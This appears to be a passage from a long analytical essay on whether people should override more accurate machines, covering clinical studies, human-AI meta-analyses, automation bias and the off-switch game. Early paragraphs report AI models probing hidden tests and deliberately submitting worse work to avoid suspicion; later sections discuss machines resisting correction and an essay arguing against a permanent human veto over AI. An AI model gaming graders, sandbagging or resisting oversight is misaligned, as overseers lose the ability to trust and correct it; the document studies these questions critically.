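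These versions of o3 differ from the one the public used, and the tests cover only coding. But similar behavior occurs in finished models. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the independent evaluator METR, in which the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained. They also cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Mythos model, after gaining access to the correct answers, deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

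How much this matters for the principle depends on how the system is graded. If a scan later settles whether a patient had a clot, and the system can't tamper with the result, it can score well only by being right. If people grade the system by reading its reports and judging whether they look sound, the record partly measures how convincing the reports are. If the system also acts where nobody will check, its record comes from a different class of cases than the unchecked ones. A simple formula raises none of these worries, because it can't respond to being tested.

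People also behave better when an inspector is watching, so Bishop and Trout's question about the alternative still applies. But hospitals have long experience of how doctors behave when unobserved, and much less of how AI agents do.

### Should a more reliable machine accept correction?

If a person shouldn't correct a machine that is right more often, perhaps the machine shouldn't let the person correct it either. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a simple version of this problem, in which a machine is trying to do what is best for a person but isn't certain what that is. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth zero. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

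Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The machine's options then have these values:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

waiting, if the person always decides correctly: 0.6 × 10 = 6

waiting, if the person decides correctly with probability *q*: 0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 10 = 10*q* − 4

If the person judges perfectly, waiting is worth three times as much as acting, because the person stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem about free information. If the person is right only with probability *q*, waiting is worth 10*q* − 4 and acting is worth 2, so waiting is better only when the person is right more than 60 percent of the time.

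Suppose the machine's action is good with probability *p*, which is more than one half, and the person judges it correctly with probability *q*. With equal stakes, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting for the person is worth 10(*p* + *q* − 1), so waiting is better exactly when *q* is greater than *p*. If the machine is right 90 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, acting is worth 8 and waiting only 7. The off-switch game with equal stakes is therefore the original principle with the roles reversed, since the machine now decides whether to defer to the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence, and give the example of a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

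Unequal stakes change the result. If a bad action costs 100 instead of 10, the 90 percent machine loses 1 on average by acting. Waiting for the 80 percent person is worth

0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 5.2

The less reliable person's veto is now well worth having, because it blocks four-fifths of the disasters and only one-fifth of the good actions.

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a machine that infers what a person wants from a series of orders. They prove that if the machine's model of the person is correct, the best policy does at least as well on average as obeying every order. Whenever the person's orders are imperfect, it does better by sometimes disobeying.

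The result can reverse if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. A household robot whose model omits noise would treat an order to stop vacuuming at night as a mistake. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, machines whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than machines that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm and made the machines more obedient. Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the machine obeys its first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain them. If it often can't, the model is probably missing something and the machine should go on obeying. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until then.

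### Who checks the machine's estimate of itself

In the off-switch game, the machine compares *q* with its own estimate of *p*, which is the estimate the overseers doubt. Suppose the machine puts *p* at 0.9 and the person is right 80 percent of the time. If the estimate is correct, the machine loses 1 point by deferring. If the true figure is 0.6, acting is worth 2 points and deferring is worth 4, so the machine loses 2 points by not deferring. It should therefore defer if there is more than a one-in-three chance that the true figure is 0.6 rather than 0.9.

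An ideal machine would already have allowed for that chance when it estimated *p*. A badly trained one might not, and its output would still be 0.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be of little use. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the danger as a machine that is overconfident in its estimate of what people want and correctly models them as irrational.

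One response is to make deference depend less on the machine's own doubts. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which extends the off-switch game to longer tasks, the machine's reason to ask for help comes from the rewards it has learned, not from uncertainty about what people want. This brings back the worry about reward-seeking, since a machine that defers for the reward may stop deferring when it expects none.

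In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks them not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct AI during the current period of development. Training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken beliefs or bad values without knowing it, and people can't yet verify its motives and reasoning well enough to tell. Anthropic admits that a model might sometimes be right to resist correction, and accepts losing the benefit of resistance in those cases. The model can still say that it disagrees and decline to take part in something it thinks is wrong, as long as it doesn't use deception or sabotage to get its way.

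This position assumes only that nobody can yet tell a model that is rightly confident from one that is wrongly confident. It doesn't require the person to be more reliable than the model. Whoever sets a policy for both kinds of model has to weigh the good actions that correction will block against the disasters it will prevent. The argument weakens as ways of checking models improve. It also depends on the overseers, because a company could correct a sound model by mistake or out of self-interest, and the model's deference would then do harm.

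### Handing decisions over to AI

Some writers think people should eventually defer to machines. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated a general version of this view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* summarizes it as the view that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible, because its beliefs are more likely to be true than human beliefs. This resembles preemption applied to humanity as a whole.

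The principle is hard to fault as a claim about beliefs, because it assumes the greater reliability that is usually in dispute. But people would have access only to a superintelligence's statements, which might be much less reliable than its beliefs if it were reward-seeking or had goals of its own. A perfect record on questions people can check wouldn't rule this out for questions they can't.

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger writing for the research organization Forethought, goes further. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, including moral ones, because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. The essay rejects a permanent human veto, comparing it to giving a complete amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, which would not improve his play.

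The Carlsen example illustrates the principle well because chess meets its conditions. Carlsen has a long public record, everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and nobody doubts that he is trying to win. Blocking a good move can also do as much harm as allowing a bad one. A veto over irreversible decisions is more like the version of the off-switch game in which a bad action loses 100.

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't propose handing over power to present systems. The essay sets six conditions:

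- There is strong evidence that the AI isn't secretly pursuing other goals.
- It is good at philosophy and willing to change its mind.
- It doesn't want to make its current values permanent.
- Its preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- It is far more intelligent than people before it takes over most decisions.
- It has done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company.

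Critics fear that people would lose power and resources as AI took over one institution after another. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people could keep control of the solar system while AI decided how to use the rest of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog also expects most future minds to be digital and thinks human rule might neglect their interests. Some fear that one company or government would build an AI to serve the builder's own interests. The essay's suggested safeguard is to require AI systems from several developers to agree. That would help only if the systems didn't share the same faults, and systems built with similar data and training methods may well share them.

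The essay's answer to doubts about AI's moral judgment has the same form as Bishop and Trout's reply about India. Human societies have a terrible moral record, with slavery, torture and needless wars, so even if AI might go wrong, that is no reason to think people would do better. This is a fair point, but the bet on VRAG relied on its record in similar places, and no AI has a record of governing. People can also vote out a bad government or repeal a bad law. Bentham's Bulldog would make an early handover reversible through a legal process, but it would protect people only if the AI respected it.

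Moral questions also have no answer key. Bentham's Bulldog, who concedes that ethics is harder to verify than many other subjects, suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI does philosophy better than the best humans. That would measure how much its arguments impress philosophers, and a system that had learned to please graders might do very well.

### What evidence would settle the matter

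The evidence needed to trust a diagnostic system or a risk score is ordinary and often easy to gather. Someone has to run the machine and the people it would replace on the same local cases, wait for the outcomes, and repeat the comparison after any major change in the population or the machine. If the machine is more accurate, there is no longer reason to doubt that its track record elsewhere carries over to that class of cases.

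If a system may be reward-seeking, a high score has to come with evidence that its behavior doesn't depend on who is grading. Researchers could repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on finished models, using tasks like those the models will do at work. A difference near zero would be reassuring, provided the model had absorbed the documents. Researchers can also monitor a model's internal activity. Højmark and colleagues report that one such monitor, used on Claude Opus 4.8, found signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Good behavior would be much stronger evidence if such monitors had first found faults that researchers had planted.

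People can gather evidence about whether their corrections are right while keeping the final say. Each time overseers block an action the system recommends, they can record its objection and its stated confidence. A blocked action has no outcome to check, so overseers could run the blocked actions in simulation or, where a mistake would be minor and reversible, let a random sample go ahead. If the system turned out to be right in most of these disputes, and as often as its confidence implied, overseers would have grounds for stopping it less often in that kind of work.

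These tests could show that an AI reasons consistently, predicts the effects of a policy and behaves the same when nobody is watching, but not that it should settle moral questions for everyone. A person could accept those results and still think that people should make the decision, because the disagreement is partly about who is entitled to decide.

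## Can people tell when the machine is wrong?

A person with no information the machine lacks could still improve on a more reliable machine by recognizing its mistakes. A doctor might work from the same chart as a diagnostic system and correctly sense that the system has misdiagnosed the patient. Since the 1960s, researchers have tested this ability by showing people a machine's answer and letting them accept or reject it.

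### The first experiments

Lewis Goldberg, whose models of psychologists outperformed the psychologists themselves, also tested judges who could see a good formula's answer. In experiments he published in 1968, they did better than before, but not as well as if they had always followed the formula.

In 1984, the psychologists Leli and Filskov asked clinicians to detect brain damage from the results of intelligence tests. A formula classified 83 percent of a new set of cases correctly. Using the same results, inexperienced clinicians got 63 percent right alone and 68 percent with the formula's answer. Experienced clinicians got 58 percent right alone and 75 percent with the formula's answer. The experienced clinicians were no better at the diagnosis but gained more from the formula, probably because they followed it more often.

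The baseball experiment described earlier, in which experts did worse than people who knew less, comes from a 1986 paper by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen. In another experiment, they asked people to judge from students' grades who had graduated with honors. A simple rule would have been right about 70 percent of the time. Participants who could earn money for accuracy used the rule less and scored lower than those who couldn't, apparently because they tried harder to find something better than the rule.

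### Managers and judges

People at work have more at stake than volunteers in an experiment, and often know more about the case. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that people hired after the companies introduced the test stayed in the job about 15 percent longer.

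Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over an available green one, or a red over a yellow. If managers made exceptions because they knew something useful, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers. Instead, when managers faced similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. The researchers found it unlikely that these managers were giving up some length of service to get workers who were better in other ways. The comparison is between managers, so it doesn't show that every exception was a mistake, and a manager who made only a few might have chosen them well.

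Judges vary a great deal in how well they override an algorithm's recommendations about whether to release defendants before trial. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail decisions in an American city where judges saw such recommendations and could depart from them. The decisions date from October 2016 onward, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. Overrides are hard to grade because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers had to develop new methods.

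They found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. Random overrides have a ratio of 1, which is below the override threshold for any machine that is more accurate than the person. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

This minority is good evidence that some professionals can override well. But a court couldn't simply give more discretion to whichever judges had the best results last year, because some of them would have been lucky. It would need to check that the same judges kept beating the algorithm in later cases.

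The judges could see the defendant in court, whereas a related experiment gave people and an algorithm nearly the same information. In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), online participants read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and estimated how likely each was to break the terms of release. The score was 1 minus the squared error, so a perfect forecaster would score 1. Participants working alone averaged 0.719. Those who made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and could then revise their own averaged 0.770. The algorithm scored about 0.80. Participants in the second group could have matched that by copying its estimate every time, but they accepted it only about 30 percent of the time.

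### The 2024 meta-analysis

The largest review of such experiments on earlier AI systems is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). They searched 5,126 papers from January 2020 to June 2023 and found 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, with 370 comparisons in total. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

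| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when AI was better | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, when choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, when creating something, such as a text | +0.19 |

AI usually helped people, but the combination usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The gain on creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Whether the AI showed its confidence or explained its answer made no significant difference on average. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the review mostly covers people who could override the AI.

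The overall figure of −0.23 may make people look slightly worse than they are. Each experiment measures the person's score and the machine's score with some error, then compares the two working together with whichever scored higher alone. The higher score will tend to be the one raised by chance. Results also varied widely between experiments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The difference between experiments where the person was better alone and those where the machine was better is much larger than the overall effect, and harder to explain by such problems.

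### The same skill with opposite results

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from a 2023 study by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

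They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI's answer. This is plausible, but part of the difference would appear even if people judged the AI equally well on both tasks. Suppose that people's errors are independent of the AI's on both tasks, and that people switch to the AI's answer in 60 percent of the cases where only the AI is right and 30 percent of the cases where only they are right. They would get about 70 percent of the reviews right, which is worse than the AI alone, and about 83 percent of the birds, which is better than either alone.

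People are equally able to tell good advice from bad in both calculations. They override the AI in 70 percent of the cases where they alone are right and 40 percent of the cases where the AI alone is right, a ratio of 1.75. Overriding improves accuracy only if this ratio is above a threshold, which is about 2.2 for the reviews and 0.6 for the birds, so these overrides reduce accuracy on the reviews but improve it on the birds.

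The actual result for the birds was 90 percent, well above 83, so Vaccaro and colleagues are probably right that skill also mattered. If errors were independent and people kept every answer they shared with the AI, people settled about 86 percent of their disagreements with the AI correctly for birds, but only about 60 percent for reviews. Always following the AI would have settled 69 percent of the review disagreements correctly.

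### Newer systems and the missing feedback

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were not generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative systems, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone, by 0.35.

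Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, or about 9 percent, included the AI working alone. The rest can show that people do better with AI, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI alone. The researchers checked the AI agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, so some individual figures may be wrong. The review also lags behind the newest models because it includes only peer-reviewed experiments. But almost none of its studies were in the earlier review, so it is strong evidence that the pattern didn't depend on one generation of technology.

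Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think such reviews underestimate people. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that a typical experiment gave participants 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they had been right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants found out the correct answers. Participants therefore usually had little chance to learn which of the AI's answers to doubt.

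When people had both explanations and feedback, the person and machine together tended to beat the better of the two alone, by about 0.3. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better one by about 0.3. The first figure is uncertain because it rests on only 24 comparisons. None of the studies varied feedback at random, so those that gave it may also have used easier tasks. Feedback also isn't always enough. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in 1989 that Goldberg's judges still did worse than a simple formula after about 4,000 practice judgments on a separate set of profiles, each with the right diagnosis on the back. But Berger and colleagues make a good case that a 30-trial experiment can't measure what a professional might learn in a year.

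### Doctors working with language models

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Access to the language model GPT-4 barely changed their results. The median score was 74 percent for doctors with only ordinary reference sources and 76 percent for those who could also use GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

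One suggested explanation was that the doctors didn't know how to question a language model. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, therefore built a version of GPT-4 that compared its own assessment with the doctor's and listed where they agreed and differed. In their trial with 70 doctors, the average score was 75 percent with ordinary sources, 82 percent when the doctor answered before seeing the model's opinion, and 85 percent when the doctor saw the model's opinion first. The paper reports the model's score alone as 87 percent in the main results and 90 percent in the abstract.

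The difference between the model and the doctors who used it could be due to chance, and the model's average came from only 30 responses. The trial is good evidence that doctors can get close to the model's level, but not that they add anything to it. The score, out of 19, also covered reasoning as well as diagnosis, so it can't be used to count good and bad overrides. Among doctors who answered first, the marks for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the model's opinion and fell in 12. They were able to use the advice selectively, although copying the model might have helped as much.

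Transcripts also suggested that when the model had already received the doctor's answer, its analysis leaned toward that answer, even though it was supposed to analyze each case independently. This makes agreement between doctor and model weaker evidence that both are right.

Later results are similar. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, which used only five cases, doctors averaged 28.97 points alone and 33.62 with AI, while the AI alone averaged 33.80. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomized test in which doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65 percent of consultations without AI and 75 percent with it. This is a useful gain, but comparing doctors with and without AI can't show whether the doctors improved on the AI's advice when they overrode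 it.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own judgments, although the same image may mislead both. A 2024 study by Yu and colleagues found that AI assistance helped some radiologists and made others worse, in ways that were hard to predict.

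### Seven clinical studies, decision by decision

Average scores don't show which advice people rejected. Campagner and colleagues, whose conditions for complementarity appeared earlier, give the full counts for seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The studies range from 7 orthopedists reading 12 spinal X-rays to 274 medical professionals judging endoscopy videos. From the counts, one can work out how often clinicians kept their own answer when only they were right and when only the AI was right. The ratio between the two can then be compared with the override threshold:

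| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final decision | Kept own answer, only clinician right | Kept own answer, only AI right | Ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 91% | 84% | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 86% | 59% | 1.45 | 2.08 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 85% | 63% | 1.34 | 2.11 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 85% | 66% | 1.29 | 1.35 |
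| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 78% | 66% | 1.17 | 0.82 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 90% | 19% | 4.70 | 0.94 |
| Endoscopy, bowel lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 64% | 23% | 2.74 | 0.72 |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the final decisions were less accurate than the AI's. In the last three, the clinicians were slightly more accurate than the AI, and the final decisions were more accurate than either. Campagner and colleagues call the first result a "dominance trap". They argue that when an AI has a large advantage, people may come to rely on it too much and stop correcting its errors.

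Their own counts suggest instead that these clinicians relied on the AI too little. In the four failures, clinicians kept their answer 85 to 91 percent of the time when only they were right, so the AI's advantage had not stopped them from correcting it. But they also kept their answer 59 to 84 percent of the time when only the AI was right. For the endoscopy videos of possible bleeding, this produced 410 good overrides and 649 bad ones.

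The AI's advantage still makes complementarity harder, because it raises the threshold. The clinicians reading heart traces were better at telling good advice from bad than those judging colitis, with a ratio of 1.45 against 1.17. They fell short because their AI was 11 points more accurate than they were, while the clinicians judging colitis were already slightly more accurate than their AI.

The two studies with the highest ratios, on spinal X-rays and bowel lesions, were the only two that used a real AI system. In the other five, researchers simulated the AI's answers. Real systems may make mistakes that experts can recognize, such as mistaking a shadow for a fracture, while a simulated mistake may have no visible cause. Two studies are too few to establish this, but it is worth testing because many laboratory experiments also use simulated advice.

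### Automation bias and its opposite

People can misjudge a machine by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice. For many years, researchers worried mainly about the second error. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* describes two examples of this automation bias: flight simulations in which faulty advice led experienced pilots to make dangerous decisions, and a study in which radiologists missed cancers because a detection system had missed them. As systems became more accurate, rejecting good advice became a larger source of error. The article suggests that people reject good advice because they want to contribute, underestimate the system even after seeing its record, and trust human judgment more.

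*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) shows how strong automation bias can be. The researchers asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and always let them decline to answer. They chose questions that their language model nearly always got wrong, and in some experiments they prepared the wrong answers in advance.

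In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 percent of the time, and people who could consult it only 6 percent. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, access to AI had these effects when no money was at stake:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Correct answers | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence, out of 100 | 30 | 76 |

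Paying people 10 cents for each right answer and charging them 10 cents for each wrong one made them consult the AI slightly less and raised the share of correct answers with AI from 10 to 17 percent. They were still far less willing to admit ignorance than people without AI. The effect was just as strong when the advice appeared on the screen automatically.

These experiments reveal a problem for anyone who uses agreement as a sign of accuracy. A person who would have said "I don't know" but instead repeats the machine's answer seems to confirm it without adding any evidence. Because the advice was wrong by design, the experiments can't show how often people would have rejected good advice. They also don't show that consulting an AI is unwise, since some leading models got most of the same questions right.

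The same people can reject correct advice and accept wrong advice. The clinicians judging colitis rejected the AI's advice in 66 percent of the cases where only the AI was right, and gave up their own answer in 22 percent of the cases where only they were right. Telling them to be more skeptical of the AI would probably lead them to give up fewer correct answers but reject more correct advice, and telling them to trust it more would do the opposite.

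Automation bias alone is therefore a poor measure of whether a person should have the power to override. The clinicians examining bowel lesions gave up 36 percent of their correct answers when the AI was wrong, the highest share in the seven studies. But they also accepted 77 percent of the AI's good corrections, which more than made up for the loss, and the final decisions were better than those of either the clinicians or the AI alone. The radiologists reading knee scans gave up only 9 percent of such answers and did worse than the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI at the right times, and 20 of them used novices. Professionals may have a different balance of errors, as these clinicians did.

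### A quiz in which people chose well

Experienced quiz players did far better in a tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues organized and reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). Twenty-three players formed teams, and each team chose two AI teammates from a pool of 16 systems. In one part of the game, the human players agreed on an answer, saw their two AI teammates' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

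The players' first answer was right 42.8 percent of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4 percent, and the final answer was right 81.7 percent. Even someone who always picked the better of the two AI answers would have reached only 77.6 percent. Gor and colleagues report a 3.9 percent rate of missed help, where players were wrong and didn't adopt a correct AI answer, and a 1.7 percent rate of misleading help, where they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

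These players were less accurate than their machines but still improved on them, contrary to the usual pattern in the meta-analyses. If errors were independent, the override threshold for the players and a typical AI teammate would be about 2. The players missed good advice or followed bad advice so rarely that they must have been well above that threshold.

The task helped the players in three ways. The organizers had commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different strengths, which made their errors more independent. In about half of the cases, the players had no answer or weren't confident in the one they had, so they had little reason to stick with it. And a quiz question contains clues that a player can use to check a suggested answer. A player who can't name the element midway between boron and fluorine can still see that "nitrogen" fits, but a bail judge can't check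 a prediction about next month in this way.

Agreement between their two AI teammates was also a good cue for players. It was their most common reason for revising an answer, and in the decisions the researchers coded, revising for that reason was always correct. Following the AI's stated confidence was right only 52 percent of the time. A confidence score of 93 percent from one system and 87 percent from another didn't mean that the first was more likely to be right.

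The same habit of trusting agreement sometimes misled players. When one AI teammate repeated their wrong answer and the other had the right one, they missed the right answer 64.5 percent of the time, and strong players were especially prone to this. When both AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, players abandoned a correct answer more than 10 percent of the time.

### Why people misjudge which cases are hard

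To override a machine well, a person needs to know which cases are hard for it. People can much more easily notice which cases are hard for themselves, and those can be quite different. The quiz players struggled with exact facts and with links between distant subjects, while the AI systems struggled with indirect references and cultural knowledge. In the film experiments, the color of a uniform seemed easy for a computer to know, but few people had ever written it down, so the language model had little text to learn it from.

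People also judge an answer by how it looks. Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of the AI systems' explanations. The best signs of a correct answer were coherent reasoning and an understanding of the question. Players were more influenced by whether the explanation contained quotations or resembled the wording of the question. Pointing to specific evidence in the question was the only feature among the best predictors of both correctness and trust.

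Even a careful record of one's own successes can mislead. In Noti and Chen's experiment, people's first estimates were at least as accurate as the algorithm's for 58 percent of the defendants, but their average score was lower. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 30 percent of a group of defendants will break the terms of release. The algorithm gives each of them a 30 percent risk, and a judge gives each of them 10 percent. The judge's estimate is closer to the truth for the 70 percent who behave, because 10 is nearer to zero than 30 is. But it is much further off for the rest:

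judge's average squared error: 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25

algorithm's average squared error: 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

The judge beats the algorithm in seven cases out of ten but is still the worse forecaster. Day to day, this judge would keep seeing evidence that the algorithm is too pessimistic, and could easily dismiss the occasional bad surprise as a fluke.

Practice can help when the results are quick and clear. When their AI teammates disagreed, players in the quiz tournament got better at picking the right answer, with their success rate rising from 27 to 75 percent over the rounds. Berger and colleagues also looked at three studies that had recorded every trial, and found that people learned to side with a better AI only when they had informative signs. Jessica Hullman and colleagues object that some experiments give even an ideal reasoner no way to identify the correct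 response. Failure in such an experiment is weak evidence about human judgment, though it would still matter in a workplace that offered no better signs.

### What would settle the question

The best test would follow experienced professionals using a current system in their own work for several months. For each case, they would record a first answer, see the system's answer and then make a final decision. Someone else would establish the correct answer without seeing the professional's answers or the system's. A randomly chosen half of the professionals would regularly learn whether their overrides were correct. Comparing the two halves would show whether the poor results so far come from a lack of ability or a lack of feedback.

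The test needs only a modest number of overrides, because on a yes-or-no question it only has to show whether more than half of them are right. About 30 will usually be enough if the true share is 75 percent, and about 200 if it is 60 percent. A doctor who overrides the system for 40 patients in every 1,000 would see 5,000 patients before making 200 overrides, so a hospital would have to pool overrides from many doctors. Pooling would hide any minority who override well, like the successful bail judges. A hospital could look for such doctors in the first half of the study and then check in the second half whether their overrides were still mostly right.

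## Which arrangements of advice and override work best?

In most of the experiments in which people overrode a better machine, the machine gave its answer and a person accepted or rejected it. An organization can change this arrangement without improving anyone's judgment. It could forbid overrides or limit their size, have people answer before they see the machine's answer, or give them only the cases in which the machine's confidence is low. It could also change how it pays people, or have them practice without the machine.

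### Committing in advance to follow the machine

The simplest policy for an organization with a better machine is to follow it every time. In *Humans Out of the Loop*, Himmelreich (2026) defends this policy by comparing decision makers to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them.

Himmelreich argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones, and so follow a machine's advice least often when it would help them most. Telling doctors to ask for help with hard cases won't solve this, because a doctor who misjudges a case as easy sees no need for help. Doctors who recognize this weakness should therefore commit, before patients arrive, to following the machine's advice. If they don't, Himmelreich thinks third parties may make the commitment for them.

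In the study of heart traces described earlier, the clinicians' final decisions were right 66 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for the AI alone. Always following the AI would have meant about one fewer error in every 25 cases.

One objection is that Odysseus faced a single, known danger that ended when his ship had passed. A hospital would commit itself for thousands of patients, a few of whom will have the equivalent of a broken leg. It could list exceptions in advance, such as patients with an important condition missing from the system's data. In the earlier example, letting the doctor override the system for 40 unusual patients raised right answers from 900 to 920. But people who want to override will be tempted to stretch the exceptions, so the hospital would have to check how often overrides under each exception are right.

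A complete ban on overrides would also stop the people who override well, like the one bail judge in ten who beat the algorithm. A court could exempt judges who keep beating it in later cases, but it would first have to let them override often enough to see whether they do.

A hospital that forbids overrides isn't restricting doctors for their own good, because a doctor's bad override harms the patient. Himmelreich's claim about third parties is therefore not paternalistic in this case. A better objection to it is that the third party may be wrong about the machine or have its own reasons for wanting people to follow it. A hospital may hope to save on staff, and a vendor profits from a reputation for accuracy. Whoever imposes the commitment should therefore have to show that the machine does better on local cases, and show it again after each upgrade. In the European Union, a complete ban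 on overrides would also conflict with Article 14 of the AI Act once that article applies to high-risk systems.

*The Human Oversight Fallacy* also questions whether people are good at checking AI, but still treats human oversight as a necessary safeguard. The two positions are partly compatible, because Himmelreich wants people out of the loop only in some situations, and someone with no say over individual cases can still watch the overall results and shut the system down.

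### Waiting for a machine that is clearly better

Some automation researchers draw a more cautious conclusion from similar evidence. Studies of pilots, ship crews and drivers suggest that people stop checking a system properly once it is right most of the time. Experts are about as prone to this as novices, and training helps little. These researchers therefore argue that an organization shouldn't use a decision tool in high-stakes work unless the tool makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient expert. They allow exceptions for special cases, such as a tool so plainly imperfect that people stay alert.

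The two policies conflict when the machine is only slightly better. If it is right 82 percent of the time and the person 80 percent, a hospital that commits to following it gets 20 more right answers per 1,000 patients than one that waits. Waiting is hard to justify if the hospital has measured the difference well and can enforce the commitment. It makes more sense if the difference is uncertain, or if the hospital relies on doctors to catch the machine's errors and they are likely to stop looking.

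On the cautious view, it is also best to divide a decision into parts and let the machine handle only those in which it is clearly better, without human checking. In 2018 New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, which handles about 2 million injury claims a year, was planning a system that could accept simple claims at once and would send the rest to staff, but couldn't decline any. Its errors could therefore cost the corporation money but couldn't deprive an injured person of cover.

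### Letting people adjust the answer slightly

People sometimes refuse to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In experiments that Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey published in 2018, people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference. Participants who could make adjustments also forecast more accurately, because more of them used the algorithm.

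A small limit also restricts the harm adjustments can do. Suppose a hospital scans anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of a disease and lets doctors move the machine's estimate by up to 5 percentage points. Doctors can reverse the decision only for patients whose machine estimate is between 45 and 55 percent. If the machine's estimates are calibrated and 1 patient in 20 falls in this range, a doctor who reversed all of these decisions would lower overall accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

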